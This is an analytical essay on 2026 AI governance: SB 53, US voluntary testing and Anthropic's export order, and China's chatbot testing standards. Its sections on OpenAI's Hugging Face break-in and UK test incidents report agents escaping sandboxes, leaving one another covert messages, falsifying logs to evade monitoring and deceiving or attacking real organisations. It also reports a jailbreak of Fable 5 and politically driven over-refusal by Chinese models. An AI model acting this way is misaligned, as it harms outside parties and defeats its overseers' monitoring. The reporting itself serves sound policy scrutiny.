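The law does this with two short provisions. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and it can be fined if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Suppose a firm commits in its framework not to release a model until outside experts have spent four weeks trying to make it escape a sandbox. If the firm cuts the test to one week, the Attorney General can sue, even though no California law requires such a test. Before 2026, the firm would have risked little more than bad publicity.

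This protects the public against companies that quietly break their promises. Anthropic gave a similar reason for supporting the law, writing that without it, competition could push developers to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". A firm that wants to keep its standards high also gains some assurance that its rivals must keep to theirs.

However, the same rule gives companies a reason to promise less. If the firm in the example had written that it "conducts testing appropriate to the risk", one week of testing might well have been enough. Its precise promise gave the public more information but also increased its legal exposure. A lawyer advising a developer who doubts the risk would recommend the vague version, and a lawyer at Anthropic might do the same.

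SB 1047 dealt with this problem by requiring protocols that an outsider could check. SB 53 has no such requirement. The Assembly committee wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only asks developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A framework must cover all ten topics, but a firm can still cover a topic badly.

Firms can also loosen their promises. They then have 30 days to publish the changed framework and their reasons. A company that is about to miss its own deadline could therefore extend it and explain why up to 30 days later. The explanation has some value, because journalists and employees can see that the company has lowered its standards, but the law does not require the reason to be good.

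KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or abandoned commitments to pause development at certain danger levels. SB 53 may have contributed to this, but competition could have had the same effect without it. Some of these companies have leaders who fear catastrophe, so blaming the trend on skeptics would be a mistake.

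### A fine of $1 million

The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, or about 0.0005% of Meta's 2025 revenue of about $201 billion. The EU's maximum fine for Meta is about 6,000 times as large. Even for a company at SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million, $1 million is only 0.2% of revenue.

A fine this small changes which option is cheapest for the invented firm in the worked example. Assuming for simplicity that a dollar equals a euro, outright refusal now costs €0.5 million on average, compared with about €2 million for paper compliance and €50 million for real safety work. A firm that cared only about money would publish nothing and occasionally pay the fine.

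The fine applies to each violation, so a firm that published no framework, no reports on its models and no account of its internal risks could face several fines at once. Five violations would make producing the documents cheaper than refusing to. But if the regulator still catches only 2% of superficial compliance, it would take more than 2,400 violations to make doing the real work cheaper than complying superficially.

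SB 1047's penalties would have been much heavier than SB 53's. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $100 million. That penalty would have applied only when a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but the Attorney General could also have asked a court to order a developer to change its conduct. SB 53's only penalty is a fine, which only the Attorney General can seek.

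The large developers have published frameworks, but the fine is too small to explain why. They must have other reasons, such as protecting their reputation, keeping customers and meeting similar duties in Europe. SB 53 probably works best on a company that would be embarrassed to break the law, and it has much less force against one that would treat a million-dollar fine as a business expense.

### What the companies published in the first year

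Anthropic and xAI both published frameworks for the new law in December 2025. xAI had already issued a risk policy that August, which included a numerical test for loss of control. Under that test, xAI would accept a model that lied in fewer than half of the cases on an honesty benchmark. An outsider could check this threshold, but it is very lenient, which suggests that requiring companies to write more precise policies would not by itself make them set stricter standards.

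Meta added loss of control to its framework a few months after SB 53 took effect. If it had trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, California's definition of catastrophic risk gave it a strong legal reason to make the change. The change does not establish how much testing Meta will do as a result.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, alleged that OpenAI had already broken the law. OpenAI had rated a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as "high" risk for cyberattacks. The group said that OpenAI's own framework required safeguards against misalignment for such a model, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI denied any violation, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

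OpenAI's reading may have been sincere, but the dispute shows that an unclear promise can help a company accused of breaking it. SB 53 also exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This is fair to honest firms, but it makes it even harder to prove that a company misled the public about its framework.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing on 10 August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The state's first annual, anonymized summaries of incident and whistleblower reports are not due until January 2027. Much of the first year's evidence therefore comes from what companies chose to publish and from accidents they could not hide.

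### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The largest of these accidents began during a safety test. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack, so it turned off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models ran in a sandbox with no direct internet access and could reach only an internal service that fetched software packages from public sources.

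According to KQED's account, the models then found an unknown flaw in the service, used it to gain greater privileges and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, then broke into its systems with stolen credentials and other methods. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions. Hugging Face detected and stopped it on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its test.

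METR investigated with OpenAI's permission and found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a covert message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI said the activity was entirely unauthorised, according to KALW's *Lawmakers demand more safeguards on OpenAI, following cyber attack* (2026).

OpenAI's leaders had warned about dangers of this general kind for years, but the company's sandbox was still not secure. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that models hacking the infrastructure around them had been "one of the topics I was focused on" there. Mission Local reported that OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, two months before the attack became public. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, accuses the company of continuing "business as usual" despite such warning signs.

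OpenAI's concern about safety helped create this risk, because a company with no interest in its models' hacking abilities might not have turned off the models' filters to measure those abilities. Such tests are still worth doing, since a developer that skips them will find out later what its models can do, perhaps from a customer's accident. But a dangerous test needs a much better sandbox than an ordinary test does, and a framework that commits a developer only to more testing could make an accident more likely.

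Companies that worry about risk may disclose more of their failures. In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly described models escaping containment, and that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI did not mean they had avoided such incidents. By September, Meta had disclosed one too. Counting public incidents is therefore a poor way to compare the safety of developers who worry about the risk with that of developers who doubt it.

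### Why SB 53 did not require a report

At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law defines four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three of them clearly did not apply. Nobody had died or suffered bodily injury because someone had stolen or altered a model's weights, or because a developer had lost control of a model. The third kind requires a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt or over $1 billion of property lost, and the damage was nowhere near that scale.

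The remaining category is harder to rule out. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs, which looks very much like deception to get around monitoring. The law makes an exception for evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED took the exception to cover OpenAI's test, but OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, not to find out whether the agents would deceive OpenAI.

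The state can reply that deceiving OpenAI to do well on a test does not show a higher risk of a catastrophe that kills dozens of people. This is a reasonable reading of a badly drafted clause, though not the only one. Snow also spoke before METR published its findings in late August. A law meant to give early warning should not depend on officials first linking an escape to mass casualties, because by then the warning may come too late.

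Wiener's compromises widened the gap. In 2025 the San Francisco Public Press reported that lawmakers had weakened a provision on reporting hacking incidents. According to Mission Local, SB 53 also didn't cover incidents, revealed later, in which agents from Anthropic and Meta had entered other organisations' systems. The Office of Emergency Services defends the narrow rule, saying that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That exemption is sensible for a stolen laptop, but much less so for an attack on another company by hundreds of agents.

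Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The bill probably would have required OpenAI to report it to the Attorney General within 72 hours. Reportable incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the critical failure of technical controls, if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The bill would have been less likely to prevent the attack. Its ban on unreasonable risks made an exception for reasonable evaluation, and its yearly audits would have begun only in 2026, so an auditor might not have reached OpenAI's sandbox before July.

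OpenAI gave METR access voluntarily but set the terms. According to Mission Local, the investigators could examine only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. Those are the matters an independent auditor would most need to examine. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), and to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI may have learned from the accident, or it may have preferred to help write rules that were coming anyway.

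### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His office's announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026), accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and one of at least 80 cyber incidents. Bonta has yet to prove these allegations. Pennsylvania's attorney general had also joined a coalition of 15 states demanding answers from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General).

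The suit shows that a narrow AI law does not protect developers from other legal claims. Misleading the public can be unlawful whether or not a company had to report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If California wins, developers will have a stronger reason than SB 53's fine to secure their test environments.

But a lawsuit after an accident mainly influences firms that expect an accident. A developer who thinks OpenAI was merely careless will conclude that it needs a better sandbox, which would be useful, but not that it should look for hidden aims in its models. And if the court gives great weight to what OpenAI knew beforehand, other developers may decide it is safer not to investigate their own models too closely. A court could reduce this danger by also holding companies responsible for risks they should have known about.

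### Attempts to override state law

While California was writing SB 53, the technology industry and its allies in Washington were trying to stop states from regulating AI. President Trump's 2025 spending package originally included a moratorium on state AI rules, GovTech reported. The House passed a ten-year version, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

Supporters of a federal override tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill. Thirty-six state attorneys general objected, according to *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (California Attorney General, 2025), and Congress left the provision out. In December 2025 Trump instead signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states with the loss of federal broadband money.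 A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so its effect depends on lawsuits, funding and Congress.

The legal argument against state rules has some merit. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has suggested that some Californian bills violate the US Constitution's limits on state laws that burden interstate commerce. A developer sells the same model in all 50 states and cannot easily build a separate one for each. But SB 53 mostly requires a company to publish one set of documents, which it can use everywhere. The constitutional objection will look more plausible if the state's rules become stricter.

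The industry also spent heavily on elections. In 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that favours light national rules. Meta created its own political funds for state elections. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group opposing Leading the Future. Wiener, who was running for Congress in 2026, received hundreds of thousands of dollars from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Mission Local. As with SB 1047, some of OpenAI's staff and its leadership backed different sides.

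The campaign has not stopped other states from following California. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. The legislature originally approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the final law caps the first fine at $1 million, the same as California's. Illinois has gone further by requiring independent audits.

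The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterms makes Congress less likely to override SB 53, but California could still lose the law. The executive order still stands, and some Democrats also prefer national rules. Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, two of the Californian members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing it. Khanna wants a federal institute to regulate the kind of training he blames for the OpenAI incident. The failed moratorium would have removed SB 53 without replacing it, but a stricter federal law would be an improvement.

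### The proposals of November and December 2026

California is now considering much stronger rules. On 10 November the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, published a guide to implementing SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends the law as a way to gather evidence while researchers are still learning which safety measures work. It also argues that the state must decide how detailed frameworks should be, build its ability to check companies' claims and make sure it hears about serious incidents. Officials could therefore make SB 53 somewhat more demanding without a new law, but they cannot add audits or larger fines by themselves.

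Eight days later, Newsom's administration proposed going well beyond this in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Under the proposal, the state would set minimum safety standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would check models during training, development and use. Companies would report more incidents and prepare verified plans for shutting their models down. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and it could also limit recursive self-improvement.

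Several of these ideas resemble parts of SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. He has not described the change as a reversal. In his veto message he asked for rules based on evidence, and his press release now cites dozens of recent incidents. He can fairly claim that the evidence has changed, though Wiener can just as fairly reply that California lost two years.

State standards would be the most important change for developers who doubt the risk. A company could no longer decide for itself how much safety was enough, so it would lose much of the advantage of writing a vague framework. Independent testing would also make it easier to catch companies that complied only on paper. A shutdown order would work whatever a company's leaders believed, but only on copies of a model that the company still controlled.

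The state has already passed two laws that could help. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. These standards will be very important if developers choose and pay their auditors, because the auditors would have the same conflict of interest that Aidan Gomez of Cohere described at bond-rating firms.

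In early December Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill that would slow the development of advanced AI and impose "speed limits", according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*. The bill and Newsom's recommendations must still pass the legislature, which removed audits from SB 53 little more than a year ago. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign any resulting legislation.

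## Meta and the voluntary US testing programme of 2026

No federal law requires American AI developers to submit their models for safety tests, but the Trump administration asks them to volunteer, and by June 2026 every major developer except Meta had agreed. When officials pressed Meta to join, it replied that it hoped to sign soon. There is no public confirmation that it did, though it has since signed a separate safety accord at the White House. Meta has been more willing to cooperate with the US government than with the EU, but the US government was asking for much less, and very little of it concerned alignment.

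### The Commerce Department's testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models for the US government. It is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. By November 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in keeping with Trump's instruction that agencies say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

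OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the centre since 2024. On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the two older ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements let officials evaluate models both before and after release. The centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that testers can see what a model could do for someone who got past its refusals. Some of the testing can take place in classified settings.

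Under this arrangement the government designs the tests, so a developer that doubts the danger cannot choose easy ones. That is an advantage over a law like California's SB 53, which lets each developer write its own safety framework. But the developer can still ignore the results, since the announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements" and includes no score that would stop a release.

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on "covered frontier models". Developers may let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before any trusted partner gets access. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, and the government may classify the benchmarks used in that decision. The order expressly creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

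### The order to Anthropic

Ten days later the administration used a compulsory power. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards meant to keep users away from its hacking abilities. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Amazon researchers then got Fable to give them information about carrying out a cyberattack.

On the evening of 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The directive did not bar Americans, but Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)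 called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the department sent it.

Anthropic obeyed but objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the technique had uncovered only minor, already known software flaws that other companies' models could also find. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

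The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added filters that block more cybersecurity requests and pass some of them to a weaker model. Customers got Fable back the next day, and some complained that it now refused basic biology questions. Anthropic also promised to do more testing with the government before future releases, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that officials had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first.

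The directive changed a product within three weeks, while the EU's AI Office spent most of its first four months of enforcement asking questions. But the change covered only one kind of misuse, and Anthropic was already taking part in testing willingly. It had worked with US officials and others to attack Fable's safeguards before the launch. Other developers could see that joining the programme would not protect them from a similar order.

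They may also have drawn the less welcome conclusion that a developer that plays down its models' dangers is less likely to receive such an order than one that publicizes them. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, who remarked that a company that calls its product a munition will eventually find a government that believes it. Anthropic had described Mythos as too dangerous for general release.

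### Did Meta sign?

On 23 June the *New York Times*, citing four unnamed people, reported that officials had been emailing Meta to urge it to join the testing programme. Reuters relayed the story in *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026) and got a reply from Meta, which said it shared the administration's goal of "robust and secure frontier AI", was still working through the details, and hoped "to sign the agreement soon". A Commerce Department spokesman confirmed only that the centre discusses voluntary agreements with companies, according to Quartz (2026).

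As of early December, neither Meta nor the department appears to have announced that Meta has signed, and no terms are public. Meta may have signed quietly, or it may have decided that a separate agreement was unnecessary once the White House finished the testing framework required by the June order.

Meta was among the companies that discussed that framework at the White House on 4 August. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the companies at the meeting agreed to it. On 29 September, Meta signed an accord with Trump on "super intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

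| Arrangement | What a company agrees to | Meta's position |
|---|---|---|
| Testing agreement with the Commerce Department's centre | Government tests before and after release | Hoped in June to sign; no confirmed signature |
| White House testing framework, August 2026 | Offering certain models for review for up to 30 days before release | Reportedly agreed |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Signed |

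Agreeing to the August framework does not commit Meta to submitting any particular model, because each submission is voluntary. Google, by contrast, said in July that it had given the government early access to the model 3.5 Flash Cyber.

### Why Meta might accept this after refusing the Code

When Meta refused the EU's Code of Practice in 2025, it complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that went beyond the AI Act. The American programme is, if anything, vaguer. According to Nolan's source, the White House has not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", two terms that help determine which models the framework covers. If vagueness alone had put Meta off the Code, it should have put Meta off this framework too, but a vague duty is much less worrying when it carries no fine.

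The programme also requires far less work than the Code. A signatory to the Code must write risk scenarios, estimate probabilities, arrange outside evaluations and justify its decision to release a model. A company in the American programme mainly has to hand over the model and answer questions. Secrecy makes taking part easier still, since journalists and competitors will probably never see a poor result.

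Meta's move away from open models removed another obstacle, since open models are difficult to recall. The framework reportedly covers only closed models such as Muse Spark, so if Meta went back to publishing its weights, its models would apparently fall outside the framework.

Meta's rivals had already joined, so Meta would lose little ground to them by joining too, and staying out made it conspicuous. But OpenAI and Anthropic had taken part for two years without persuading Meta to follow, so peer pressure probably doesn't fully explain Meta's decision.

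The American government also has more power over Meta than the Commission does. Meta has withheld products from Europe during disputes with regulators, but it can hardly withdraw from its home country. An export order like the one Anthropic received would be especially damaging for Meta, because most of its users live abroad. The administration had also shown that it would use its buying power. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a contract dispute over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". This pressure supports the description of the reviews in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) as "voluntary, at least in name".

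Even so, avoiding a shutdown is not an overwhelming reason to volunteer. Suppose a new model would earn $5 million a day. A shutdown as long as Fable's, 19 days, would cost $95 million in sales. A full 30-day review would postpone $150 million in sales if the company could not release the model in the meantime. A company that cared only about money would therefore volunteer only if it could do other launch preparations during the review, or if it feared a much longer shutdown. Officials reportedly want models as close to launch-ready as possible, which leaves few preparations to do. But in June nobody knew how long Anthropic's models would be offline, and a frightened company might well have expected a shutdown much longer than 19 days.

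The public record does not show which of these reasons mattered most to Meta. Meta replied 11 days after the order to Anthropic, but it was already negotiating by then, and the talks may have begun before the order. None of the reasons depends on what Meta's leaders think about loss of control. A company that considers an AI takeover science fiction could accept government tests for hacking ability without changing its view.

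### What the tests cover

When the Commerce Department renamed the centre in 2025, it told the staff to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The May announcement refers to "national security-related capabilities and risks" and does not mention alignment or loss of control.

Testing what a model can do is different from testing what it tends to do. An official might remove a model's safeguards and ask it to break into a server. If it succeeds, the official learns that the model could help a criminal or a hostile state. To learn about alignment, the official would have to give the model an ordinary task with an opportunity to cheat, and see whether it breaks into the server without being told to. The first test is still somewhat relevant to loss of control, since a model that cannot hack is less likely to escape. But a developer could do well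 on every test of the first kind without doing any alignment work.

Cybersecurity tests can reveal misaligned behaviour by accident. Nolan reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, recorded 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during such tests in July. Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had given them internet access and switched off important safeguards, but its researchers still do not fully understand why the models acted against real targets.

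Meta disclosed a similar accident in the week of the August meeting. During a cybersecurity test, Muse Spark 1.1 had gained unintended internet access and broken into another company's systems, where it made unauthorized changes. Irregular, the contractor that had misconfigured the test, stressed that the model had not escaped from a sandbox. The error therefore looks more like the contractor's than the model's. Even so, a government test that measured only Muse Spark's hacking ability would not have shown Meta whether the model would stay within its assignment.

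The September accord comes closer to addressing this problem. It includes independent audits and protections against unintended system access, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). Meta therefore made at least a promise about containment within two months of disclosing its accident. But *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the commitments as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". A skeptical developer can sign such an accord and decide later how thorough its audits should be. The White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force, which would make that decision harder to avoid.

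### A secret framework

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the testing framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration had no plans to publish it. More than a month later it was still secret, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported.

Critics with very different politics objected. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy institute, called the secrecy "baffling" and attacked "secret, voluntary rules", according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook cannot protect the public if only the companies know its contents. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market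 think tank, feared a "de facto licensing regime". Smaller developers worry that customers will prefer models that seem to have official approval, which open models apparently cannot get.

The administration can answer Thierer by pointing to the June order, which rules out mandatory licensing, but this is only partly convincing after what happened to Anthropic. Forlini found it unclear whether national security was the reason for keeping the framework private. There is a good case for hiding the test questions, because a developer could train its model to pass them. It is much harder to justify hiding which models the framework covers, or what happens when one does badly. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether Meta has kept its side of the arrangement.

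### Who controls the testers

In November the Associated Press reported that the administration had asked staff at the centre to report informally to a White House office, raising concerns about the centre's independence (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). In a May announcement, the centre's director, Chris Fall, had called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding advanced AI. But the announcement also placed the centre under the direction of the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, so it was never independent of the administration. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee advanced AI in public view.

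Political control could distort the results, because officials might go easy on a company that the president likes or look for faults in one that he has attacked. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, said he could not tell whether the order to Anthropic was "lawfare" against one company or extreme caution about national security. A developer that already doubts the danger could easily dismiss a bad result from such officials as politics.

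Lutnick's department runs both the testing centre and the export controls that took Fable off the market. The tests therefore have more force than "voluntary" suggests, since a worrying result could lead to an order to take the model off the market. This gives developers a reason to share as little as possible, especially if they think the government exaggerates the risk. Publishing the standard for such an order in advance would make them less afraid to disclose a problem, because they could judge whether it was serious enough to trigger one.

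## China's mandatory pre-release testing of chatbots

Since August 2023, companies have had to assess a chatbot's safety and register it with the authorities before offering it to the Chinese public. Unlike under the American testing programme, they cannot stay out or ignore a bad result. The assessment now includes asking the model forbidden questions to see whether it refuses. Most of these questions concern politics, crime or discrimination, not loss of control, but China's system is still the clearest case of a state making developers train particular behaviour into their models, whatever the developers believe.

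### The Interim Measures and the register

The legal basis for the testing is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, encourages separatism or harms the nation's image. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress translation, 2023). An earlier draft would have required the assessment for every generative AI service offered to the public. The final wording is vague, but it most clearly covers chatbots that millions of people can ask about politics.

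The Measures cover only services for the public in mainland China. A company can do research on a model, or use one internally, without registering it.

A company with its own model makes a national filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, through a local office. A company whose app calls a model that someone else has filed needs only a local registration. According to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), 1,245 services had completed the national filing and 955 apps the local registration by 31 October 2026. The national figure was 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Each app must display the name of its model and the filing or registration number.

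*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the "filing" procedure as government approval. The CAC can fine or shut down companies that do not comply.

### The numbers a model has to reach

The technical details are in *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but its stated purpose includes supporting the filing procedure, so a developer that ignored it would risk its launch.

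| What the developer checks | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Random sample | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Filtered training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable in both |
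| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The 5% limit on data sources and the 90% pass rate are requirements in the main text. The other figures come from an appendix of reference methods.

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight are kinds of content that violate socialist values, including subversion, terrorism, pornography and harmful falsehoods. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Twelve cover commercial wrongs and violations of other people's rights, such as copyright infringement and defamation. The last two, gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, matter mainly for sensitive services such as medical advice.

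This rule is largely performance-based, but some parts are prescriptive. For example, the developer must keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords and update it every week.

### How a developer passes

The developer starts by cleaning its training data. Before collecting text from a website, it checks a random sample, and it must not collect from the site if more than 5% of the sample is unacceptable. It samples the data again after collection, then filters everything with keywords, human checks and classifiers, which are models that sort content into categories.

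The developer also has to write its own test questions. The main question bank needs at least 2,000, covering every language and medium the service offers, with at least 50 for each kind of discrimination or political violation and 20 for each of the other risks. The developer must also write at least 500 questions that the model must refuse and 500 that it must answer. The questions the model must answer have to cover China's political system, history, culture and heroes, among other subjects, so a model that avoids talking about China should fail. The developer must update all the questions monthly.

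The standard suggests training the refusals through safety fine-tuning, which is further training on examples that show the model how to respond. The workers who label these examples must first pass an assessment that covers the relevant law, and a second person must review every safety example. The developer then tests the model, corrects it and tests it again. The 90% pass rate applies to the model's direct output, before any other software has processed it, so the developer has to change the model itself and cannot rely on a filter alone.

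The developer submits its results when it files. The standard's 2024 predecessor, translated in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, already required providers to include their assessment report. Officials can also check the models themselves rather than trust the report. According to a Carnegie Endowment account that Pan and Xu quote, specialised CAC teams audited how well models handled politically sensitive questions.

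Without such audits, a developer could keep drawing new samples of its own questions until its model passed. A model that refuses only 93% of forbidden questions would still reach the required 95% on about one in ten samples of 300 questions.

Once a chatbot has launched, its developer must reassess the model after every important update, keep monitoring what users type, and suspend those who repeatedly enter illegal content. From April to July 2025, the CAC ran a campaign against the misuse of AI. The CAC reported that the developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and that the security company 360 got better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content.

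### How Chinese models behave

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. Some answers were also badly wrong. One Chinese model called Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

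The gap was much smaller for 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models were not simply worse or more cautious in general. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model in the study from before the Measures took effect. Pan and Xu rightly treat this as suggestive, since ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its low refusal rate, and their study does not prove that regulation caused the refusals.

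State propaganda in the training data, a rival explanation for the refusals, may well colour a model's answers, but it does not seem to be enough to make a model refuse. A study in *Nature*, which Fortune (2026) describes, found that several American models could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state media, at rates of 3% to nearly 10%. One of them, GPT-4o, refused none of Pan and Xu's questions.

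Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, ran a more careful test on newer models. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government, so that the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented country. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the request concerned China. They also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to criticise the government, even when the request was for a rally supporting the government. Earlier research found a similar pattern in China's censorship of social media. The experiment can't show which stage of development produced the refusals, but general caution would not explain why a model refuses a request more often when it concerns China.

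The models also refused some criticism that involved no organising, although they could distinguish criticism from organising when asked. A developer has reason to be overcautious, because a forbidden answer could harm it far more than an unnecessary refusal. The standard's 5% limit on unnecessary refusals does little to prevent this, because the developer writes the harmless test questions itself. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao.

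### Why the rule works

A company that refuses to take part loses the right to offer its chatbot to the Chinese public, a penalty that takes effect much sooner than a fine after a long investigation. Foreign companies comply too. Apple has no obvious commitment to core socialist values, but its Apple Intelligence service has completed the filing, according to a headline listed in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

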